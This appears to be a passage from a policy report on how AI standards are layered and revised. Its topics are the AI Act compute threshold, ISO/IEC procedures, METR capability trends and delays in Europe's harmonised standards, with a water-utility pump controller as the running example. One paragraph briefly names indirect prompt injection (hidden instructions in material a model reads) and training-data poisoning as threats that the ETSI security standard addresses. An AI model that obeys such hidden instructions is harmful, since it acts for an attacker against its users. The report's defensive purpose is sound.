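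Undated references also cause a problem in harmonised standards because citation in the Official Journal has legal effect, and an undated reference would extend that effect to text that did not exist when the Commission assessed the standard. In its request, the Commission requires references to be "clear and specific" and to identify every specification the standard covers, which favours dated references. It also tells the committees to avoid chains, in which one standard refers to a second that refers to a third. A single undated reference in such a chain makes the content of the first standard uncertain.

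Undated references are safer where a change to the cited document cannot turn a pass into a fail, such as in a bibliography or a note that recommends further reading. In a contract, the water utility should date every reference and state who pays if both sides agree to move to a newer edition.

### General standards with sector supplements

Bisconti and Galisai's proposal to leave thresholds to sector profiles also helps keep standards current, because a committee can change the water-supply figures without reopening a standard that hospitals and railways use. They suggest that the general standard contain "hooks", places where a profile can insert its own targets. For example, the general standard might define how to test whether a system copes with unfamiliar data. A clinical profile could then set the minimum share of sick patients that a triage system must detect, while a rail profile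 would use the same test with different limits. Laboratories could keep their tools and staff when either limit changed.

Functional safety already works this way: the car industry's ISO 26262 is an adaptation of the general standard, IEC 61508.

In its request, the Commission permits sector specifications but acknowledges that the committees cannot always write them for every use. Where they don't, the standards must at least offer a range of technical solutions for providers to choose from. Bisconti and Galisai also warn of a gap between authorities. A water regulator and the AI authority might each assume that the other has checked the controller.

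### The 10²⁵ threshold: a number that aged

Legislators can also write a number into a law so that it can be amended without reopening the rest. The AI Act does this for general-purpose models with systemic risk. To fall into this category, a model must have "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This test is abstract, so to make it easier to apply, the Act presumes that a model meets it if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

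*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives several reasons for counting operations. A developer can estimate the number before training starts, outsiders may be able to check it without seeing the model's design, and it roughly tracks both capability and cost.

The Act's compute threshold has aged quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, used about twice the threshold amount of training compute, and that Grok-3, released in 2025, used 46 times that amount. Its list, which stops around mid-2025, contains 33 models above the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. Erben and colleagues think such thresholds work best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so by the end of 2028 the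 Act's threshold might cover about ten times too many.

That is a reason to raise the threshold, but developers also keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation, which is a reason to lower it. If they cut the amount needed by two-thirds each year (an illustrative rate), a model that took 10²⁵ operations could be matched two years later by one that took about 10²⁴, well below the threshold. Whether the threshold should go up or down therefore depends on its purpose. It should rise with the frontier if regulators want to examine the few most advanced models, but fall if they want to examine every model with a certain dangerous ability, at least until society has learned to cope with that ability. The Act's wording suggests the first purpose, since it compares models with the most advanced ones.

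Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it twice a year. The reviews matter more than the new number because the computation used for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, growth would offset a tenfold increase in the threshold in 17 to 20 months. Epoch AI projects that the number of models above 10²⁶ will grow from a few in 2025 to over 200 by 2030.

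Erben and colleagues also describe a threshold that adjusts automatically, for example one set at a tenth of the largest known training run. It would need no amendment, but a company planning a model could not be sure whether the model would exceed it, because that would depend on how much compute its competitors used for training in the meantime.

The count also misses some models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) discusses a biology model trained with 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold. It argues that the Commission could still classify the model as posing systemic risk, because the Act allows it to designate models below the threshold. An imperfect threshold is more tolerable if the Commission uses this power.

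Changing the number is legally simple. Under *Article 51* (AI Act Service Desk), the Commission can amend it by delegated act, which means the Commission changes details of the law on its own and Parliament and the member states can only object. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany were pressing for a higher number to ease the burden on their own companies, and that the Commission planned to brief governments that September. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that a review was among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April, the Commission had still not committed to an update, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

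The text of the Act as of 27 July 2026 still contained the 10²⁵ threshold. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that six days later the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on these models, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Act requires the Commission to change the number "when necessary" but sets no date for deciding whether a change is needed. A number kept separate from the rule therefore also needs a review date, somebody responsible for the review, and a note of its purpose.

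### Abstract text lasts, specific text guides

Critics of layering object that it moves the difficulty without removing it. Abstract text lasts because it commits nobody to much, but builders and auditors have to guess what it requires. Specific text is easier to apply but soon goes out of date. New Zealand's phrase "undue dampness" stayed in use but failed to protect tens of thousands of houses. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) makes a similar complaint about "systemic risk", arguing that the AI Act turns uncertainty about these models into a legal category instead of resolving it. Meyers and colleagues, who favour neutral wording, concede that it can be easier to game and harder for small firms to apply. Amazon and Microsoft were among their paper's supporters, and large companies can more easily afford the lawyers that abstract rules require.

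The usual reply is that separate sentences can do the two jobs. An abstract sentence states the aim and remains the final test, while a specific one beneath it gives a safe way to comply for now. If the specific sentence expires, the aim still applies, and a provider can use a better method at any time by proving that it meets the aim. Erben and colleagues take this approach to measuring training computation. They doubt that anyone could write a rule for every training technique, since new ones can appear in less than a year. Their general rule is to count all computation that directly contributes to the deployed model's learned parameters, with exceptions under stated criteria.

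This reply is convincing only if the specific layer exists. A provider that has the aims of the AI Act but no finished standard is in much the same position as a New Zealand builder in 1995. The reply also depends on the upper layer staying the same. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and less than two years later amendments postponed its high-risk duties. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the amendments also moved most AI requirements for machinery into a separate law, so the boundary between general and sector rules has shifted too.

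Another weakness is that decisions in the lower layers can be political even when they look technical. The choice between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ determines which companies must assess their models for systemic risk, so two governments lobbied over it. Parliament debates laws in public, but few people outside the industry follow their annexes. Numbers that determine who in the public bears a risk or cost should therefore stay in a layer where outsiders have a say, even if that makes them slower to change.

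The same applies to the state of the art, because somebody has to decide what it is. The committee decides when it publishes a standard. Between editions, the provider decides first, and an authority or court may disagree later, usually after an accident. For general-purpose models, the people who know the current methods best work for the companies being regulated. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for over 80% of deployments, so "accepted as good practice" could come to mean whatever those three do.

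A standard cannot remove this advantage, but it could require the provider to record which practice it treated as the state of the art, on what date and from which sources, and why it rejected any stronger method it knew of. An auditor could then compare the records of several providers. If four pump companies compare neighbouring sensors and a fifth calls this experimental, the fifth would need to justify that claim.

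### Ten requirements for the pump controller

A drafter can sort requirements by what would make them wrong. A requirement belongs in the law if only a change in what society wants could make it wrong, and in a document that can be replaced within months if a new version of the AI model could. The table applies this test to the water network, with illustrative figures and review intervals.

| Requirement | Layer | Reason | Review |
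|---|---|---|---|
| A person can intervene and put the pumps into a safe state. | Law | The aim is the same for any technology. | 10 years |
| The stop control works without the AI controller's software. | General standard | Any software can freeze. | 5 years |
| A named person approves each retrained model. | General standard | Company organisation changes slowly. | 5 years |
| The log records every command, its inputs and the model version. | General standard | Investigators need these for any model. | 5 years |
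| Dangerous failures occur less than once in 10 million hours. | Water-supply profile | The public's tolerance of risk differs between sectors. | 5 years, with public consultation |
| The controller loses access to the pumps within 10 seconds of a stop command. | Water-supply profile | The limit depends on how fast pressure becomes dangerous. | 5 years, and after a serious accident |
| SHA-256 links the log entries. | Annex to the general standard | Someone may find a way to break it. | 1 year, or at once if it fails |
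| Operators notice at least 90% of planted sensor faults. | Annex to the water-supply profile | Better screens may make a higher rate achievable. | 2 years |
| Tests use a stated collection of faults and weather scenarios. | Test set | Providers learn the old cases, and new models fail differently. | 6 months |
| The local regulators hold 3 to 5 bar. | The utility's own specification | The range depends on this city's pipes. | 1 year, and after major work on the mains |

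The stop clause drafted earlier mixed three of these layers, so a city with stronger pipes would have needed the whole clause changed. Since nobody has yet written a water-supply profile, the utility can put those rows in an annex to its contract.

Some figures do not belong in any published layer. The pressure monitor may miss at most one dangerous event in about 570, but that number follows from the failure limit and how often the controller causes such events. The provider should keep it in the safety case and recalculate it after each retraining. If it were in a standard, it would be wrong for every controller that caused dangerous events at a different rate.

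Replacing the test set every six months brings back the problem of comparing results over time. Examination boards deal with this by repeating some questions from one year to the next. The utility's testers could do the same by keeping 50 of 100 planted faults unchanged and replacing the rest. They would have to keep those 50 secret, including from the provider, which might otherwise train the next model on them. If operators catch about 60% of the repeated faults, two results have to differ by about 19 percentage points before the difference is unlikely to be due to luck, so the repeated faults would reveal a large decline but not a small one.

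## Ways to revise a standard, and how fast each one is

A standard can require a new test set every six months only if someone can approve one that quickly. The ordinary ISO and IEC procedure takes about three years. Both organisations offer quicker routes, and some publishers work outside both. The quicker routes save time mainly by needing fewer people to agree, which affects how much buyers and regulators will rely on the result.

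### The ordinary ISO and IEC procedure

Since 5 October 2026, ISO and IEC have worked under a single set of procedural rules, which ISO (2026) had announced to its members in May. Under these rules, which ISO/IEC (2026) publish as Part 1 of their Directives, a new standard goes through six stages:

| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The committee's participating countries vote on whether to start. Two-thirds of those voting must agree, and on a large committee at least five must send experts. | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it |
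| Preparation | The experts write a working draft. | No fixed time |
| Committee | The countries comment, and the experts redraft until there is consensus. | 8 to 16 weeks a round |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote and comment. | 12 weeks |
| Approval | National bodies vote on the final text, which can no longer change technically. | 6 weeks |
| Publication | The central office corrects errors and publishes. | Up to 6 weeks |

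A draft passes the enquiry and approval votes if two-thirds of the participating countries' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A draft that passes enquiry and needs no technical changes can go straight to publication.

Once countries have accepted the proposal, the project has 36 months to reach the approval stage, with one possible extension of up to 12 months. ISO and IEC automatically cancel projects that miss the deadline. According to slides by the Japanese standards bodies JISC/JSA (2026), projects already running are not exempt. A project that uses its full 36 months takes about 180 weeks, or three and a half years, from proposal to publication.

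Votes and one round of comments account for only 38 of those weeks (12 + 8 + 12 + 6). The committee spends most of the rest writing the text and dealing with comments, since it must respond to every one. Shorter votes would save less time than a better first draft or more people to work on it. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (2026) reports over 4,500 experts and over 500 standards in development in the joint committee on information technology, the parent of SC 42. That is about nine experts per standard, and many of them have full-time jobs elsewhere.

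Committees could already move faster under the old rules, which had routes that took from nine to 36 months, according to Standard Norge's training material, *Kurs II kompendie del A*. The new rules abolish the separate tracks but keep some shortcuts. A revision needs no proposal vote unless it widens the scope, and the chair can skip the committee stage. In the best case, a finished draft needs 12 weeks of voting and up to six weeks for publication. CEN and CENELEC have allowed a similar shortcut for some of the delayed AI Act standards.

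From May 2027, ISO and IEC documents will have a stability date, until which users can expect the text to stay the same. For a first edition, this date can be at most five years away. Before then, the committee decides whether to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw the document. Confirming it can put off the next date by up to 12 years, which is a very long time for a standard on AI, but the committee may choose an earlier date and can start a revision at any time.

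Smaller changes have their own procedures. An amendment changes part of a standard without opening the rest to comment. A correction can fix an error but cannot update outdated information. A clarification answers a user's urgent question, normally within four weeks, but cannot change a requirement. If a laboratory asked whether a button on a tablet counts as a "stop control", the committee could clarify the term. Shortening the 10-second limit to eight seconds would require an amendment and a vote.

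### How far AI moves in three or five years

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that AI agents can complete in about half of their attempts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that in the original data this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Trout and colleagues give a faster current pace, with the length doubling every four months.

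If the length doubles every *d* months, then over *t* months it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*):

| Doubling time | Three years of drafting | Five years until review |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 512 | 32,768 |
| 7 months | 35 | 380 |

Suppose agents can complete a one-hour task when a committee starts work, and the committee finishes three years later. By then, agents could handle a task that takes 13 weeks of full-time work if they improve at the faster rate, or just under a week if they improve at the slower rate.

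Over five years, the faster rate would take agents from one-hour tasks to tasks that would take a person 16 years. That figure is not a reliable forecast, because METR has no tasks close to that length to test models on. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computation. METR also warns that its trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks, and it had measured human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks.

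Uncertainty about the doubling time affects the table far more than uncertainty about a single model's estimate. METR's upper estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times its central estimate, a difference that models make up in under five months at a doubling every four months. Using a doubling time of four months instead of seven raises the growth factor from 35 to 512. Even a factor of 35 is large enough that a committee should not assume the agents it is writing about will resemble the ones its readers use.

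The lag can also be longer than either column shows, because the stability date only prompts the committee to decide what to do with the standard. If the committee waits five years and then spends three on a revision, the old text stays in force for all eight, and sentences from its first draft are 11 years old when the new edition replaces them. To publish a new edition in year five, the committee has to start in year two. The rules allow it to start even earlier, as soon as the current edition reaches the enquiry stage.

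Some clauses stay valid even as controllers become more capable. Groundwater takes just as long to enter the pipes, and the operator takes just as long to work out what is wrong. The relay that cuts off the controller also works as well as before, provided the more capable controller can't reach it.

Clauses can become outdated when they assume something about what the AI can do. Suppose a standard requires a utility employee to approve each plan before the maintenance agent carries it out. When a plan covers an hour of work, the employee can read it properly. Three years later, one plan may cover 13 weeks of work across the whole network. The utility would still comply, and an auditor would find a signature for every plan, but the approval would protect residents much less because the employee could no longer read each plan properly. A committee could look for such clauses by asking how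 well each one would work if the agent did a hundred times as much between human decisions.

### Quicker documents and what they give up

ISO and IEC publish three kinds of document that can contain requirements or agreed recommendations without going through the full procedure.

| Document | Who has to agree | Usual voting and comment time | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Standard | Two-thirds of participating countries' votes, with no more than a quarter of all votes against | 38 weeks | No limit |
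| Technical specification | Two-thirds of participating countries' votes | 20 weeks | No limit |
| Publicly available specification | More than half of participating countries' votes | 8 weeks | 6 years |
| International workshop agreement | The participants in the workshop | None | 6 years |

A technical specification is meant for subjects that are still developing, or for drafts that did not get enough support to become full standards. It does not go through the enquiry vote of all national bodies. ISO/IEC TS 8200, on controllability, is one example.

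A committee can publish a publicly available specification to meet an urgent market need. This takes fewer votes than a technical specification. If 30 countries vote, a technical specification needs 20 in favour, while a publicly available specification needs 16 and can pass with 14 opposed. ISO and IEC must convert a publicly available specification into another kind of document or withdraw it within six years. The car industry's ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, will reach that limit in 2030.

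A workshop agreement doesn't need national votes. The organisers must announce the workshop at least 90 days ahead, and any organisation can register. ISO or IEC then publish whatever the participants agree on. The process could take only a few months. However, the agreement reflects only the participants' views, and the companies with the most to gain can most easily afford to attend. Organisers can limit how many people each company sends, and anyone affected by the document can appeal within eight weeks.

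Two specifications on the same subject may offer competing solutions, and so may two workshop agreements. This is useful while nobody knows which method works best, but a buyer who sees "meets an ISO specification" has to ask which one. Governments also have less reason to rely on these documents, since the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade gives special status to international standards. In the EU, only a full European Standard can become a harmonised standard and create a presumption of conformity. A contract can cite any of these documents, so the water utility could include a technical specification in its tender immediately.

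ISO and IEC can also adopt a finished document from another organisation. This takes about five months: a four-week committee vote on whether to start, a 12-week vote by national bodies, and up to six weeks for publication. The committee cannot improve the text during adoption. If the comments call for immediate technical changes, the adoption ends and the document has to go through the ordinary procedure.

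### From ETSI TS 104 223 to EN 304 223

A publisher can also use a quick document as the first version of a full standard. ETSI did this with its requirements for protecting AI systems against attackers. It completed the technical specification, TS 104 223, on 15 April 2025, according to the sample of ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). ETSI had a draft European Standard, EN 304 223, in September and published the final version in December, eight months after completing the specification.

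UKAuthority's *ETSI publishes principles for cyber security of AI* describes the specification as 13 core principles, broken down into 72 that users can track, covering a system's whole life from design to retirement. One principle is to enable human responsibility for the system. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* lists poisoned training data and indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or a repair report, among the threats that the European Standard addresses.

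SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* reports that national standards organisations reviewed the text and formally approved it, which gave it more authority. Estonia, for instance, put it into force as a national standard on 31 December 2025. But approval did not give the standard legal effect under the AI Act, and the Estonian catalogue lists no directive or regulation for it.

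Eight months was quick partly because much of the work on the text came earlier. A presentation by ETSI's Scott Cadzow (Cadzow, in *Polish presidency AI workshop*) traces the specification to a public consultation on a British code of practice. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* also traces it to the guidelines on secure AI development from the British and American cybersecurity agencies, which appeared in November 2023, about two years before the European Standard. It also helped that security engineers already agreed on much of the advice and that the specification is only 15 pages long. A standard setting how many residents a pump controller may make ill would probably have met more resistance.

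This route lets users start early. A utility could have cited TS 104 223 in a tender in May 2025, and the committee could have learned from the utility's experience before the vote. But by Christmas the utility would have had a superseded document in its contract, and would have had to compare the two texts or stay with the old one.

### Standards that never stop changing

The standard for HTML, the language of web pages, can change on any working day. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) used to publish it in numbered editions, including version 4.01 in 1999 and version 5 in 2014. Browser makers had meanwhile set up their own group, WHATWG, which dropped version numbers in 2011 and has edited a single "living standard" since. For some years the two groups published slightly different texts. In 2019 the W3C agreed to leave HTML to WHATWG.

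Anyone can propose a change to WHATWG's living standard. The editors normally accept it once at least two browser makers support it, none strongly objects, and someone has written tests for it. Shared automated tests then show which browsers follow the new text. WHATWG keeps a permanent copy of every past version and publishes a review draft every six months, so a contract can cite a fixed text.

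This works well because a few companies make nearly all browsers and can update them overnight on billions of devices. The water network has relays in 60 pumping stations, and technicians have to drive to each station to update them. An auditor also needs to know months in advance which text will apply. The politics differ too, because four companies (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) sit on the group that steers WHATWG, and few residents would accept that arrangement for the safety of their drinking water.

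Building standards are a closer model. ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, put its energy standard for buildings, 90.1, under continuous maintenance in 1999. Anyone can propose a change to any clause at any time, and the committee has to respond. After public review, ASHRAE publishes accepted changes as addenda, then collects them into a new edition every three years. Designers who want the latest requirements can use the addenda, and others can work from the current edition until the next one is published.

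ASHRAE has kept to this schedule for two decades, but American states choose which edition to put in their building codes, and some still enforce editions more than ten years old. Faster publishing moves the delay to the legislators unless they also agree on how to adopt new editions.

UL 4600, the standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, went through three full editions in under three years, in April 2020, March 2022 and March 2023. The third extended it to self-driving lorries. The standard's form helps to speed up revision, because a committee that learns of a new kind of accident can add a prompt for safety cases to address without first agreeing on a test or a limit. Each maker then has to decide what the prompt means for its own product.

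ISO and IEC also have procedures for frequent changes. They can appoint a maintenance agency authorized to update part of a standard. ISO does this for its list of currency codes, which must change when a country introduces a new currency. They can also keep a standard as a database and change one entry at a time. With the default periods for comments and votes, each change takes about six months. A committee could keep the pump controller's test faults in such a database and just about manage the twice-yearly update the test set needs. It would need a separate arrangement for the faults that must stay secret.

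### Government drafts and private standards

NIST has tried to speed up drafting, the slowest part of the ordinary procedure. In its Zero Drafts pilot, which began in 2025, it collects public comments, writes a preliminary standard and offers the text to a standards body as a starting point. The pilot first covered the documentation of AI models and datasets, then testing and evaluation. Votes and comment periods take only 38 weeks of a three-and-a-half-year project, so drafting is a sensible place to try to save time. However, the national bodies can still reopen any sentence, and some may object to starting from an American text. The pilot is too recent to have produced many results.

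NIST's work on AI agents goes further in publishing material before any formal standard exists. In early 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an agent standards initiative that supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols and security research. One question is how an agent should identify itself and prove what it is authorised to do, as the maintenance agent must whenever it asks another company to close a valve. Developers can adopt a useful protocol within weeks.

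China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and version 2.0 a year later. The new version added a principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. ISO could not complete a full revision nearly that quickly, but TC260's framework is non-binding, and the committee didn't need dozens of countries to agree to the changes. Companies still have to wait for the more detailed standards that build on the framework, or guess what they will contain.

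The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company updates AIUC-1 every quarter, the fastest fixed schedule among these examples, and needs no national votes to do so. If attackers find a new way to hijack agents in February, the April version can require a test for it. The company's interest in insurance gives it a reason to keep the requirements relevant, since an outdated test can lead insurers to cover systems that are too risky. The same interest also gives it a reason to make the standard commercially attractive, and no outside body has to approve the result.

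AIUC-1 changes every quarter, so a buyer needs to know which version a certificate covers. Adoption by ISO would give the standard ISO's authority but slow its updates, because each revision would have to go through the adoption procedure again. That procedure takes about 22 weeks, which is longer than the 13 weeks between updates. The publisher could offer ISO one stable version a year or every few years and keep the quarterly updates as a separate supplement.

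### Triggers, expiry dates and transition periods

Any publisher can help users prepare for a revision by stating in the standard when and how it will happen. The simplest way is to set a review date, but this works poorly by itself because an overworked committee can confirm an outdated text in a few minutes.

A trigger is an event that starts a review, whatever the date. Obvious triggers are a serious accident, a broken security method or a new edition of a cited standard. Trout and colleagues recommend updating AI standards in light of incident trends, using common templates for incidents and insurance claims. They point to the Closed Claims Project in American medicine, which pooled malpractice claims and used them to improve practice, which helped reduce deaths sharply. A frozen sensor may cause trouble at one utility only once in ten years, but 200 utilities that share their records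 would see about 20 cases a year.

Waiting for an accident before revising a standard is too late, so failed tests and near misses should also trigger revision. Suppose operators should notice 90% of planted sensor faults, and the utility plants 20 each month (illustrative figures). Operators who meet that rate will miss two a month on average. A trigger set at five or more misses in a month would then go off by chance in about 4% of months, or about once every two years. If the operators' true rate fell to 70%, it would go off in about 76% of months. A trigger set at three or more misses would react faster, but chance alone would set it off in about a third of months, and people would soon ignore it.

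With an expiry clause, a document lapses unless somebody renews it, as publicly available specifications do after six years. This puts the burden on those who want to keep the text. The danger is that a useful requirement disappears because a committee was short of staff. For a safety requirement, the clause should therefore name what applies after expiry, and that should be inconvenient enough that somebody acts. The utility's contract might say (the periods are illustrative):

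> The provider shall review the test faults every six months, and within 30 days after operators miss a real sensor fault. If the provider has not completed a review in nine months, the controller shall only recommend pressures, and the operator shall set them.

Under this clause, a missed deadline costs the provider the main benefit of its product but leaves the residents with water.

Version numbers can also show whether a system needs to be checked again after an update. Software developers often change the first part of a number when an update may break something that used to work, and the second part when it shouldn't. A standard could do the same. A provider whose system meets version 2.1 would then know that it also meets 2.2 but has to be checked against 3.0. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call for versioned protocols of this general kind, with a machine-readable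 file that describes the risks of each AI system. The utility's purchasing software could then reject a controller whose file refers to an old version. The file only repeats what the provider has declared, so somebody still has to check it.

A transition period gives users time to move to a new edition. When ISO and IEC revised their information-security standard, ISO/IEC 27001, in October 2022, certified organisations had three years to switch. A single period for every change makes little sense for AI systems. The provider might need two years to replace relays in 60 stations but only a month to run a new test set. If somebody breaks the hash function that protects the logs, even a month may be too long. The new edition should set a deadline for each substantial change and specify whether companies can mix clauses from the old and new editions in the meantime, which is risky if the clauses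 depend on each other.

### What frequent change costs, and how to choose an interval

Wasi and colleagues warn that standards can entrench large companies when smaller ones cannot absorb the cost of compliance. Frequent updates make this worse, because most of the work is the same however many controllers a company sells. If reading an update, comparing it with company procedures and repeating the affected tests costs, for illustration, €10,000, then four updates a year cost €40,000. That is 4% of revenue for a supplier with sales of €1 million, and 0.04% for one with €100 million.

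The number of standards adds to the work of revising them. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects, and reports that companies are unsure which rules to follow. If each standard were revised every five years, more than one new edition would appear every working day, on average. Faveri and colleagues stopped updating their own report in October 2025, a month before it came out, because the field was moving so fast.

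Auditors have to learn each new version and remember the old ones. If certificates last three years and the standard changes every quarter, certificates for a dozen versions will be in force at once. Two auditors are then more likely to reach different verdicts, because neither has seen many cases under any one version.

Frequent changes also make it harder to compare results, as METR's measurements show. Its original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, and METR had to build longer ones as models improved, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* labels the results as version 1.0 or 1.1, so readers can tell which tasks produced each result. But METR did not re-estimate models from before 2023 with the new tasks, so it cannot directly compare the two versions' growth rates over the whole period. A standards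 body that replaces a test should plan to run some old systems through the new one.

A simple calculation helps to weigh these costs against the cost of an outdated text. Let *C* be the total cost of one revision to the committee and all users. Suppose the harm from outdated text grows steadily, so that each year of age adds *a* euros to the yearly harm. If the committee revises every *T* years, the average cost per year is

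*C*/*T* + *aT*/2,

which is lowest when

*T* = √(2*C*/*a*).

If a test set costs €50,000 to replace and annual harm rises by €400,000 with each year of the set's age, the best interval between replacements is √(100,000/400,000) = 0.5 years. If a general standard has the same growth in harm but costs €5 million to revise, the best interval is √(10,000,000/400,000) = 5 years. These figures are illustrative, but they show why parts of a standard that are cheap to replace should change more often.

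Because of the square root, the best interval between revisions only halves if AI starts to change four times as fast and the harm from outdated text grows four times as fast with it. So the doubling times in METR's data are a reason to revise AI standards more often than standards for bolts, but they don't justify speeding up revision in proportion to the pace of AI.

The formula doesn't account for the fact that providers bear most of the cost of a revision while residents bear most of the harm from an outdated test. A committee made up mainly of providers is therefore likely to choose too long an interval, even if everyone on it is honest, because its members know their own costs in detail and can only guess at the harm to residents. The formula also assumes that harm grows gradually. A new kind of attack can suddenly make a test useless, so a scheduled review date needs to be paired with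 triggers for an earlier review.

A committee should also wait to revise a requirement until people have used it long enough to learn whether it works. Four utilities that each test their operators twice a year would produce eight results a year. A committee that revised the pass mark every quarter would have two new results each time, while one that waited two years would have 16.

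## How Europe's AI standards ran late, and what was done to speed them up

JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, writes Europe's AI standards. Unlike most standards committees, it had a deadline set by law. It started work on the European Commission's first request in 2023. The Commission cited the first finished standard in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, almost 41 months after the request. That is a normal pace for one standard under the ordinary ISO timetable, but the request covered ten subjects, and the AI Act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026.

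### From the first request to the first citation

The Commission adopted the request on 22 May 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal. The final text entered into force in August 2024, so for more than a year the experts were drafting requirements for a law whose wording could change. In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays.

In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft. The European Commission later told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the main problems were the requirements' level of detail, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. Ideally, such problems would be settled at the start of a project, but the drafting was then in its second year.

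The European Commission replaced the request on 23 June 2025 and set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, less than ten weeks away. CEN and CENELEC had two months to submit an updated work plan, so they could have submitted it about a week before the standards were due. They also had to report on progress every three months, an interval longer than the time they had to finish the standards. It seems unlikely that anyone expected the committee to meet this deadline. The new request stays valid until 28 February 2027.

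The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee all their committees, stepped in that autumn. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports a first decision on 30 September, about proposals for new projects. The boards made a larger decision at a meeting on 14–16 October. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts. If a draft then passed its public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without the usual formal vote. The aim was to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. When the boards made this decision, the high-risk duties were still due to start on 2 August 2026, so even the accelerated plan would have delivered the standards after that date.

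EN 18286, on quality management, was the first draft to reach public enquiry, on 30 October 2025 according to the Longterm Wiki. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, to 14 October. The Commission's assessment and the paperwork therefore took three months. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, confirms that the presumption of conformity covers only Article 17, on quality management, so CEN-CENELEC's announcement that the standard "changes everything" overstates its effect. The amending regulation of July 2026 also lets all small and medium-sized companies meet the quality management duty in a simplified way, an option previously open only to the very smallest.

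### Where the drafts stood in December 2026

In early December 2026, EN 18286 was still the only cited standard of the five in this table.

| Subject | Document | Latest step | Cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Adopted 12 July 2026 | 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Public enquiry from May 2026; German comments closed on 11 November | No |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Public enquiry from May 2026 | No |
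| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | German comments closed on 7 October 2026 | No |
| Transparency | Shared a working draft with logging and oversight until early 2026 | No adopted standard | No |

The history of EN 18286 allows a rough forecast. Comments on its draft closed in Germany on 20 April 2026 (DIN, 2026), and the Commission cited the standard 177 days later. At the same pace, the Commission would cite the standard on human oversight in early April 2027 and the one on risk management in early May. The risk management standard could easily take longer, because people disagree more about acceptable risk than about how a company should keep its records.

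Both dates fall after 28 February 2027, when the Commission's request expires. The Commission extended the earlier request when replacing it, and would probably have to do something similar again.

If the forecast holds, the maker of the pump controller will have the cited risk standard about seven months before its duties start. That is enough time to rewrite a risk file or run a new test of the operators, but it may not be enough to redesign the hardware in 60 pumping stations. The company would therefore be wise to work from the drafts now and keep a list of the clauses most likely to change.

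### Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and its fixed dates

The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun to apply. It postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for uses listed in the AI Act itself, and by a year, to 2 August 2028, for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. The regulation's recitals cite the late standards as a reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment, so the duties might have been postponed even if the standards had been ready on time.

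The Commission had proposed linking the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other support. Parliament and the member states adopted fixed dates instead. The recitals contain no explicit argument for preferring fixed dates, although they stress legal certainty and the need to avoid further delays.

The case for fixed dates is fairly strong anyway. If the start date had depended on the standards being ready, a company could not have known in 2026 whether to prepare for 2027 or 2028. Committee members whose employers would rather not have the duties at all would also have had an incentive to prolong the drafting, which fixed dates remove. The drawback is that the duties may start before the standards are ready, which the postponement was supposed to prevent.

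The regulation also clarifies a grace period. A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the relevant date may generally keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it makes no significant change to the design after that date. This gives providers a reason to put a first unit on the market in November 2027. A provider that keeps retraining its model may soon lose the exemption.

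### If the standards are still missing

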